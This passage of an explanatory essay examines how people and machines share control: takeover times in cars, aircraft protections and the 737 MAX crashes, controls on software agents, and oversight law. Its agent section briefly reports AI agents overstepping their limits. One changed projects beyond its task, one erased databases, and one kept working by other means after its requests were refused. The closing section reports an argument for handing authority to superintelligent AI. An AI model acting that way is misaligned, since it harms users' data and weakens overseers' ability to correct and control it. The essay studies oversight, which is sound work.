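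Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, tested the arm with a 54-year-old woman and a 28-year-old man. The participants had two minutes to pick up a cube and place it on a box. The woman succeeded in 78% of her attempts with help and 22% without it. The man succeeded in 46% with help and never without it. Pratt's "100 percent" is correct for one of the four cube sizes, which the woman moved successfully in all nine assisted attempts.

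Downey and colleagues didn't tell either person when the help was on, but they report that both "recognized when the assistance was active". Neither said it interfered with what they were trying to do, and both found the task much easier with it. This suggests that people can accept help they notice, but it contradicts Pratt's claim that the help was imperceptible.

The computer phased in its help as the hand neared an object. Each object had a cone-shaped zone around it, 25 cm long. When the hand entered the zone, the computer treated this as a sign that the person wanted the object and began blending its own commands with theirs. According to the study's formula, the person's share of control over the hand's movement fell from 99% at the edge of the zone to about 25% halfway in and 0.1% at the grasping position. The person still decided when to close the hand, and could regain full control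 by steering out of the zone.

In another test, the man had to lift one of two cubes, and the computer did not know which one he had to lift. He succeeded in 22 of 24 attempts with help and 11 of 24 without, and with help he lifted the wrong cube only once. In a similar test by Muelling and colleagues, he lifted the correct block 32 times out of 36, and only one of the four failures came from a wrong inference about what he wanted. But there were only two possible goals, and he could correct the computer by moving the hand away. If a car made a wrong inference about what its driver wanted at 70 miles per hour, the driver would have much less time to correct it.

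### Telling a mistake from an intention

Goal inference treats each movement as evidence of what the person wants, so if someone accidentally steers towards the wrong cup, the computer may help them reach it. The selective copilot in the Lunar Lander experiment avoided this problem by intervening only when its action was better for every possible landing site, but a driver who crosses a lane line may have a good reason.

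Information about the driver's attention can help the machine tell lapses from deliberate actions. Imagine 100 cases in which a car crosses a lane line without signalling, 90 of them deliberate and 10 caused by a lapse. Suppose drivers are looking at a phone in 2% of the deliberate cases and 60% of the lapses, which is an average of 1.8 deliberate cases and 6 lapses. The probability of a lapse therefore rises from 10% to 77% if the camera detects a driver looking at a phone, and falls to about 4% if it detects that they aren't.

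These numbers are invented, but they show why it makes sense to link a driver camera to the guardian. The guardian can then step in earlier when the driver is looking at a phone, without causing as many false alarms, and wait when the driver has just checked the mirror.

### Estimating ability

A distracted driver can recover quickly by looking up, but a drunk or exhausted one can't recover during the trip. Euro NCAP treats closed eyes as a microsleep after one to two seconds and as sleep after three. It classes a driver as unresponsive if their eyes stay closed for six seconds, or if they don't look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning. Cars can earn separate points for detecting drowsiness and for detecting the effects of alcohol or drugs.

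For drowsiness and intoxication, the car's response earns three times as many points as the warning. This seems sensible, because a warning can't restore a drunk driver's ability to drive. But the car may take up to ten minutes of driving at 50 km/h or more to detect that something is wrong, so a drunk driver could finish a short trip before it does.

In *Toward AI Standardization*, Huang, Lo and colleagues (2025) propose AI that changes its role to suit the driver's state. It would be an adviser when the driver needs only information, a co-pilot when they need some help with the controls, and a guardian in an emergency. In one example, the co-pilot notices that the driver is distracted and offers to "handle speed until you're ready".

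Having the car do more of the driving when the driver is distracted could prevent a crash, but it would also turn a guardian into an autopilot whose supervisor isn't paying attention. Drivers might learn that the car does more of the work when they look at their phones. Slowing the car down would be safer than making it more comfortable to be distracted.

### When each side has a model of the other

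The person and the machine must each be aware of the other because either may have to act without hearing from the other. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the robots handled communication blackouts by using a model of their operators' wishes, while the operators tracked the robots with a simulation.

Pratt concluded from this that, as a rough rule, a machine needs more autonomy when it can exchange less information with the person. He compared this to raising children, who ask fewer questions as they become more independent. He called the two-way models "highly effective" but didn't say how much worse the teams would have done without them.

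A driver who looks at a phone for four seconds creates a similar blackout. The driver relies on a memory of the road, while the car has to estimate what the driver would do if they were watching. But traffic can change completely in that time, so the driver's memory may go out of date much faster than the operators' simulation did.

### People who satisfy the monitor without paying attention

Drivers also learn how the monitor works. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study in which drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do similar things while using Volvo's partial automation than when driving unassisted. In a second study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely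 to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

The president of IIHS said that drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Its lead researcher was more hopeful. In IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*, she said that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to make sure drivers become more attentive. A camera that tracks the eyes should be harder to get around, although a driver can still look at the road while thinking about something else.

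If a monitor warns drivers who are already paying attention, they may ignore it or switch it off. n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reports that the beeping of the new European systems annoyed testers. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows the organisation to withhold points if drivers have serious trouble accepting a system on the road. But What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that road tests that measure false warnings are still about three years away. Until then, buyers will find it harder to learn how often a car gives false warnings than whether it detects distraction.

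### Privacy

Some people object to having a camera pointed at them at all. *European cars are spying on their drivers* (Reason, 2026) warns that the technology could spread to the US, and *All new cars in the EU now require a camera* (Poultney, 2026) also presents the European rule as a threat to privacy. But n-tv reports that even data-protection advocates are satisfied with the rule.

How much privacy drivers lose depends largely on what data the car keeps. To apply Euro NCAP's distraction limits, the car needs to store only where the driver has looked over the past 30 seconds. It can delete each image as soon as it has calculated the direction of the driver's gaze, and no data has to leave the car.

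To know its driver well, a machine needs to keep much more data. Fridman wants cars to track the driver's state over "hours, days, months, and years", and to collect video of drivers to train better software. A long record could help with inferring goals, as in the earlier example, because a machine that knows a person's habits can often guess sooner what they want. But an insurer or employer could also use the record to see how often the person drives tired or looks at a phone. A car can warn about a four-second glance without such a record, so carmakers should have to give a separate justification for keeping one.

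## Controls that let a person step in

A driver can watch the road closely, understand what the car is doing and still crash because there is no time left to act. To step in, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm, and it has to cover all of these steps plus the time the action takes to work.

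Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour) sounds an alarm because it can't handle a hazard ahead, and its driver needs 8 seconds to start braking: perhaps 2 to look up, 3 to work out what is happening, 1 to decide to brake and 2 to get their hands and feet into position. The car covers 240 metres in that time. With braking of 8 m/s² it needs another 56 metres to stop, so the alarm has to sound almost 300 metres before the hazard. If the car detects the hazard only 150 metres away, the driver will hit it before touching the brake.

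The car can give the driver more time to take over by slowing down as it sounds the alarm. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it will have travelled 176 metres after 8 seconds and slowed to 14 m/s. The driver can then stop in another 12 metres, for a total of 188 metres instead of 296 without the early braking.

If an AI agent deletes a folder in half a second, a better stop button won't help a person prevent it. In one of the experiments where drivers reacted fastest, they took 0.87 seconds on average to brake when a red stop sign appeared, even though they knew what to look for and what to do. Someone reading an agent's commands as they scroll past will be slower.

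One solution is for the agent to ask for approval before deleting anything and wait as long as the person needs to decide. This works only if the person recognises the danger from a description of the deletion. The other solution is to make the deletion reversible. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, the person has 30 days to step in instead of half a second, but someone still has to notice the loss in that time.

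### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from an alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

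The table shows how much some conditions changed the average. The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Looking at a screen without holding it | 0.29 seconds slower |
| An alert with sound or vibration instead of only a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |
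| Having already taken over once in the experiment | 1.00 second faster |
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |

Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety, because the drivers who crash are the ones slowest to take back control. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a presentation of the same results, cautions that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest. Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread of times.

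The 8 seconds in the example is slow but realistic. In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020), 16 people in a simulator searched for arrows on a laptop while the car drove itself, then took back the steering with no deadline. After a spoken request they took 5 seconds on average, and 95% had taken over within 8 seconds. When they had to start the takeover themselves after finishing the searches, they took 9.5 seconds on average. Many held the wheel for a while before asking for control, perhaps to make sure they were ready.

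A slow takeover can therefore be a careful one, which helps explain why drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In an earlier review, Radlmayr and Bengler found that longer time budgets led to slower but better takeovers, and judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues considered 10 seconds adequate. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 300 metres in 10 seconds, about the distance the driver in the example needs. A car can give that much warning when a map shows that its permitted stretch of motorway is about to end, but seldom when another car swerves in front of it.

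Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. According to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

The best recent evidence from real roads on what happens after a takeover comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars. In 2,031 of them, the car was following another vehicle and still closing on it when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than it had been in the five seconds before. Drivers who braked or steered had usually begun just before the automation switched off.

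This doesn't mean the drivers made matters worse. They probably took over because the gap was closing, and brakes need time to work. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. A time budget that ends when the driver touches the brake is therefore too short, and a car's emergency braking should keep working while the driver takes over.

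Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the most dangerous takeovers. In 97 of them, the video showed a vehicle that the car had recorded late, in the wrong place or not at all. These drivers had to notice the problem without the car's help, like the driver approaching the undetected truck.

### Gradual and sudden transfer

Most cars hand back control all at once, although drivers may need up to 15 seconds to steer steadily again, according to studies that Maggi and colleagues cite. The car could instead keep helping while it hands back control in stages.

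Maggi and colleagues compared several ways of handing control back to drivers. After taking the wheel, drivers had 2, 7 or 15 seconds, with different amounts of steering help, before they had to change lanes, sometimes with a car in their blind spot. Drivers who had 15 seconds crashed half as often as those who had 2. But one version gave no steering help during the wait, so the benefit may come from having time to settle in before a difficult manoeuvre rather than from gradual transfer. The simulator also had only one screen, which made the other car hard to see.

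Handing over control gradually can confuse drivers about who is steering. When the car asked drivers to take over but kept steering strongly, they put less effort into steering, and some wandered in their lane once the help stopped. Yet drivers generally reported having most of the control throughout.

In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues tested a simpler method on 32 drivers in a simulator. After the alert, the car averaged the driver's commands with the automation's, giving them equal weight. The vehicle ahead braked as hard as it could, either at the same moment as the alert or a second later. On average, drivers kept a larger safety margin with shared control, even though they generally braked later. But in the more urgent case, several drivers crashed while sharing control.

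Fixed shares are risky in an emergency for the same reason as averaging two swerves. If the driver brakes fully and the automation doesn't brake, an equal split makes the car brake only half as hard as it could. Sharing makes more sense for steering during a planned handover, when there is time to spare, than for an emergency stop.

### Bumpless transfer between pilot and autopilot

An autopilot can hide a growing problem. Suppose damage to a wing makes an aircraft roll to the left, and the autopilot keeps it level by steering more and more to the right. When it can't steer any further, it disconnects. If the pilot's controls are centred, the correction vanishes and the aircraft rolls before the pilot has understood why. Engineers call a transfer *bumpless* if the aircraft's motion doesn't jump when control changes hands. To achieve this, the pilot's first command should start from the autopilot's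 last one, and the transfer should happen before the correction reaches its limit.

*Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) proposes using how much correction the autopilot has left to decide when to alert the pilot. If a control surface can move 20 degrees and the autopilot is already using 15, a quarter of its range is left. The share left is 1 − |u|/u_max, where u is the current command and u_max is the largest possible one. A sudden change in this share suggests that something is wrong, even if the aircraft is still flying level.

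They tested the idea on 15 people, only one of them a pilot, who used a joystick to keep an aircraft's nose on a moving target. Partway through, a fault changed how the aircraft responded, and an alarm signaled the person to take over. The "bump" was the increase in tracking error from the 10 seconds before the fault to the 10 seconds after it. It was 82 when the alarm sounded immediately, 26 when the change in spare range triggered it 1.1 seconds after the fault, and 216 when it sounded after 5.5 seconds.

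The late alarm was clearly worse, but the measure exaggerates the jolt. With that alarm, people took control 6.6 seconds after the fault, so the failing autopilot was still flying for most of the 10 seconds. There is also little reason to think a short delay is better than an immediate alarm, because the tracking error over the whole flight was almost the same (348 and 354). The timing made no clear difference with a milder fault, but only three people faced it.

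### Six controls for a software agent

Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent mistakes a folder with the only copy of a customer's photographs for an outdated one. The table shows how six common controls might save the folder and how each could fail.

| Control | How it could save the photographs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advance limits | The agent can delete files only in a temporary folder | Someone has stored the photographs there |
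| Plan approval | The person recognises the folder's name in the plan | The plan mentions only "outdated files" |
| Permission prompt | The agent asks before it runs the delete command | The person approves without reading |
| Pause and redirect | The person stops the agent while it is still searching | The deletion finishes before they react |
| Checkpoint and rollback | The person restores an earlier copy of the disk | The copy left out that folder, or has expired |
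| Final review | The person notices that the folder is gone | There is nothing left to restore |

Two studies describe how programmers use these controls, based on what the programmers say they do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners a year later and then surveyed 115 more.

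Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention, and they work as fast as the agent does. About half of the people surveyed set them. But these limits cover only what somebody thought of, and an agent can stay within them and still do too much. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Some developers in the earlier study spent a long time on lists of forbidden actions, while others kept the default settings.

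Approving a plan lets a person catch misunderstandings before the agent has done any work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers drafted plans with the agent, split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves. The developers found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needed. Several also treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent then did. One looked only at the plan and the result, so he could easily miss a step that wasn't in the plan.

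The developers in that study rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent partway through often failed. One developer said the agent didn't get back on track even when she gave it the right information, so she had to stop it, rewrite her instructions and start again. In the later survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. People may have become more willing to step in as agents took on longer tasks, but the two studies had different participants and questions.

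Rollback is the best protection against fast mistakes, but it can't make leaked data secret again. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the coding company Replit that erased databases, a mistake that can be undone only if there is a separate backup.

These developers discussed final review more than any other control. It can catch mistakes of any kind, but it is slow and comes after the agent has acted. Developers found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and had to reread all of it after every correction because the agent might have changed something else. Many took shortcuts, such as skimming the changes or accepting code because it passed its tests, and both of these would miss a silent defect like the missing refunds.

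### Permission prompts under time pressure

Permission prompts give people as large a time budget as they need, because the agent waits for an answer, but many people use little of it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Deadlines make people review less carefully. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because he was rushing to finish something. Another said of reviewing code with three hours left, "I'm not going to read anything." He tests the result and ships it if it works.

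People say they save their attention for risky requests. In the survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This policy is sensible, but people may not follow it. For example, most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the clearly dangerous command.

Salerno and colleagues cite an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, and Anthropic's newer figure is 97%. It is hard to stay careful when almost every request is harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful reader who spends 10 seconds on each will spend almost three hours reading safe requests for every dangerous one they find.

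### Asking less often, at better moments

An agent could ask fewer questions, and ask them where the answers matter most. Claude Code users reject plans about 13 times as often as permission requests. Plans may contain more mistakes than single commands, but people also seem to have more to say about a plan, which describes the agent's purpose as well as its next action.

Long tasks also need some questions partway through. Suppose an agent works through 20 steps of three minutes each and makes a mistake in step 3. It will spend 51 minutes building on the mistake if the person checks only at the end, but only six if the person checks after every five steps. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end.

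Letting people write their own rules has been less successful. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ting Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automatic reviewer. When people could decide in advance, they mostly chose "ask", so they were still prompted, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

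Software could instead use a person's past decisions to learn when to ask for approval, but the person may have been tired when they made them. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect habit or a deadline, so a system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. Otherwise, someone who clicks "allow" 50 times to get home sooner could end up with an agent that no longer asks.

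One proposal is that a prompt should show whether and how the person can undo the action, and that irreversible actions should need extra confirmation. The agent would then direct its questions to actions that can't be rolled back. A person's answer is most valuable when they know something the agent doesn't, such as whether a customer still needs a set of photographs.

### What an intervention control needs

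The person must be able to reach the control when trouble starts. A driver holding a phone has to put it down first, which probably explains much of the extra 1.33 seconds. An agent's owner may be away from the computer, so the agent needs a stop command that works from elsewhere. The command must also stop any helper agents that the main one has started, or they will keep working. One of Salerno's interviewees couldn't tell what these helpers were doing.

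A control that lets a person step in must be fast enough for a slow person on a bad day, even after counting the delay before their action takes effect. If no person could be fast enough, the designer has to use advance limits, approval, rollback or an automatic response.

People need partial control as well as a way to stop the system completely. In a second design by Eraslan and colleagues, the autopilot keeps flying after a fault, and the pilot adjusts a setting that makes it follow its commands less exactly to keep more steering range in reserve. The pilot judges how serious the damage is, while the autopilot makes the rapid corrections. With software agents, people need to be able to refuse either a single action or a whole approach. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting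 his refusals. With a single "deny" button, a person can't specify whether they mean "don't open the password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password."

Stopping must leave the system in a *safe state*. If a car responds to a stop command by switching off its steering halfway round a bend, it creates a new emergency. An agent that stops while moving customer records may leave some in the old location and the rest in the new one. It should normally finish or reverse the current step before stopping. Because that takes time, it also needs an emergency stop for when the current step is causing the damage.

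Finally, people need to practise stepping in. Drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled were a second faster at their second takeover, and a car moving at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres in that time. Most drivers get no rehearsal before they need it. Programmers can rehearse much more easily, by deleting a test folder and restoring it. Until they try, they don't know whether the backup works or how long restoring it takes, so they don't know their time budget.

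## Who has the last word when person and machine disagree

Every system in which a person and a machine share control needs a rule for which one prevails when their commands conflict. Most machines should stop when a person tells them to, but an emergency brake that gave way whenever the driver's foot was on the accelerator would fail to prevent some of the crashes it is designed for.

*Arbitration between Driver and Automation* (Kelsch, 2012), a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, gives the example of a car approaching a fork in the road. The driver wants to go one way and the software plans to go the other. If the designers haven't chosen a rule, the outcome depends on something arbitrary, such as whether the motor is stronger than the driver's arms. Designers have three main options.

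| Rule | Example | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person always prevails | A clinician dismisses a red alert | The person is mistaken or unconscious |
| The machine prevails in a defined emergency | The car ignores the steering wheel during an emergency swerve | There is no emergency |
| Force or persistence decides | A driver overpowers the steering motor | The stronger or more persistent party is wrong |

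The last rule needs care even when the right party wins. Suppose a driver takes control by applying more than 2 newton-metres of torque to the steering wheel and loses it below that. If the torque hovers around 2, control will switch repeatedly between driver and machine. The usual fix is to set two thresholds, so that the driver gains control above 2 newton-metres but gives it back only below 1.

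Kelsch prefers to call the whole process *arbitration*, a negotiation that has to produce a shared intention and a suitable action in the time available. The car might inform the driver, then warn them, and intervene only if they don't respond. But in simulator tests of emergency steering, with motor torques from 4.5 to 9.9 newton-metres, researchers had not yet found a setting that let drivers override the car but still let it complete its correct swerves. The later experiment with soft and stiff motors showed the same trade-off.

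### The case for a machine that doesn't ask

Many engineers believe that a person must have final authority over automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that who should have it depends on the situation. They consider a driver who hasn't braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. The computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes.

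A warning prevents a crash only if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then responds in time. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so it prevents at least as many crashes as a warning does. False alarms are equally common either way, but a needless emergency stop does more harm than a needless beep.

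Inagaki and Sheridan don't put numbers on these harms, but invented ones can show how the balance works. Suppose a crash does 100 units of harm, a needless emergency stop does 5 on average (because another car will sometimes hit the braking car from behind), and a needless warning does none. Suppose also that 60% of drivers respond to a warning in time, and that automatic braking always prevents the crash. The table gives the total harm from 1,000 alarms raised while the driver isn't braking.

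| Real emergencies among the 1,000 alarms | Harm if the machine only warns | Harm if the machine brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| 111 | 4,440 | 4,445 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,950 |

In general, the machine should brake when

q(1 − r)C > (1 − q)B,

where q is the probability that the emergency is real, r is the probability that the driver would respond to a warning in time, C is the harm of a crash and B is the harm of a needless stop. With these numbers, braking is better if more than about 11% of the alarms are real.

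The threshold falls as time runs out. If it is too late for any driver to respond, r is zero and the machine should brake even if only 5% of the alarms are real. Waiting also gives the machine more evidence, as Inagaki and Sheridan point out, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond. A machine that can act on its own can therefore wait longer than one that can only warn.

### Being right when it matters

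The argument holds only if the machine's estimate of the hazard is sound when the machine and the person disagree. A machine can be very accurate overall and still be unreliable in those cases.

Suppose a computer raises 1,000 alarms and 900 of them are real. In 890 of the real emergencies, an alert driver is already braking, so the two agree. In the 100 false alarms, the driver sees a clear road and doesn't brake. They therefore disagree 110 times, and the computer is right in only 10 of those, or 9%. Although 90% of its alarms are real, 9% is below the 11% threshold, so the computer should leave the decision to the driver.

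The driver's failure to brake is evidence that the road is clear, but only if the driver is watching it. If a camera detects that they are looking at a phone, their failure to brake is much weaker evidence against the machine's estimate. Designers therefore need to measure how often the machine is right when it disagrees with the driver, preferably an attentive one, because overall accuracy doesn't show this.

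People may also object to a machine that is right. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car. With *hard protection*, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. With *soft protection*, the wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still force it to turn. Hard protection prevents the most crashes because it works even when the driver is determined to change lanes.

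In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, the computer never made a mistake, and drivers who ignored its warnings still got into accidents. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking but didn't fully accept hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan suspect that people don't mind a machine doing what they have failed to do, but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. They propose soft protection as a compromise, though some crashes still happen when the driver overrides it.

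### Limits on an Airbus pilot

Airbus has used hard protection in airliners since the A320 entered service in 1988. Computers stand between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, as in the fighter jets that Pratt compared Guardian to. In normal operation, they prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising its nose so far that the wings stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing chose soft protection for its 777, whose pilots can go past similar limits by using more force.

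Hard limits help a pilot who needs all the performance the aircraft has. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and the captain landed the A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The limits in the flight software let him pull the stick fully back in the last seconds without risking a stall. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that starting the auxiliary power unit had improved the outcome, partly because it kept these protections working. One drawback was that the software softened some of the captain's nose-up commands just before touchdown.

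The machine's estimate was sound on that flight, but it was wrong on a Lufthansa A321 in November 2014. The aircraft had three sensors measuring its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. German accident investigators found that two of them had frozen in similar positions during the climb. The computers used the readings from the two that agreed, rejected the correct reading from the third, and lowered the nose against the pilots' commands to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet.

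The crew recovered, took advice from the airline's engineers by data link, and switched off part of the system supplying the bad data. This disabled the protection, and they landed safely. They needed the time their altitude gave them and a way to override the computers. Europe's aviation regulator later issued an emergency instruction telling crews how to disable the protection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

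Two crews on the Boeing 737 MAX had much less time. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail.

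MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so every activation was a false alarm and would have been for the rest of the flight. Good average reliability doesn't protect against this kind of error, because the same fault keeps producing the same wrong answer.

In principle, the pilots had the last word, because they could stop MCAS by pressing the trim switches on the control column, which move the stabiliser the other way. But MCAS started again if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

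Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The pilots could have cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches between their seats, as the crew of the same aircraft had done on its previous flight. But the checklist for a runaway stabiliser described continuous movement, and this one kept stopping and starting. The control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and other alerts indicated that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. A message that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have been more helpful, but it didn't work on this aircraft or most others of its model, because Boeing had mistakenly tied it to an optional display.

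Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to do so in a simulator in 2012, and called the result "catastrophic".

After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots of the switches. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's hand wheel against the force of the air. The preliminary investigation found that the motor later had power again, and that MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. Knowing about MCAS was not enough, because switching off the motor also removed the pilots' easiest way to undo what MCAS had already done.

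The US Federal Aviation Administration required changes to both the information and the controls before it let the aircraft fly again in 2020. MCAS now compares the two sensors' readings and doesn't act if they differ too much. It acts once for each event instead of repeatedly, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling the column. The sensor-disagreement alert has to work on every aircraft, and pilots must train for these failures in a simulator.

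Inagaki and Sheridan never favoured a machine whose estimate is wrong in every dispute, so these crashes don't refute their argument. But the crashes show how much a designer has to establish before relying on it. The Air Force's ground-collision system also takes over completely, but the pilot can still override it.

### What the law requires of the person

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic gives the driver the last word. Most European countries have joined it, but the United States has not. Kelsch quotes the convention's rule that "Every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Another of its articles, which Inagaki and Sheridan quote, requires drivers to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. A strict reading of that requirement would forbid a car from braking by itself.

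Governments have since amended the convention twice to allow for automation. Since 2016, a system that influences how a car drives has satisfied these duties if it meets international technical regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention therefore allows a system that the driver can't override, as long as the technical regulations permit it. Since 2022, an automated driving system has been able to satisfy the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver, but only within a country whose national rules it complies with.

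Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

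Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The general deadline had been 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft because they have their own safety legislation, and an ordinary coding agent isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

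Article 14 requires most of the information and controls that a supervisor needs, but it is less certain that they will work. Manheim and Homewood object that policymakers claim without evidence that human oversight is effective. They warn that a person whose job is to approve a computer's decisions can provide only a "veneer" of oversight if the system was not built to respect that person's judgement.

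### Who is answerable?

A person whose oversight is only nominal can still be blamed when something goes wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to hold an operator responsible for an accident just because the operator formally had all the authority, when there was almost no time to decide and act.

Cases where the human supervisor had some chance to intervene are harder to judge. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving.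 Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

She was at fault, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and had removed a guardian that might have helped. A company that relies on a supervisor should have to show that an ordinary person in that role would get the information they need, have enough time to respond and have a control that works. If the supervisor needs eight seconds to respond and the alarm leaves three, the alarm's designers decided the outcome. The same standard should apply to an employer who expects a programmer to read the thousandth permission request as carefully as the first.

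When the machine has the last word, responsibility should shift from the person to the company behind the machine. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars that the government authorises as self-driving. The company behind the system answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for that driving but must respond to a request to take over, which is fair only if the request comes early enough for them to do so.

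### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about who should have the last word once AI is much more capable than people. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. Their reasoning resembles Inagaki and Sheridan's. They say that once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They point to self-driving cars, which they think people should prefer once statistics show the cars are safer.

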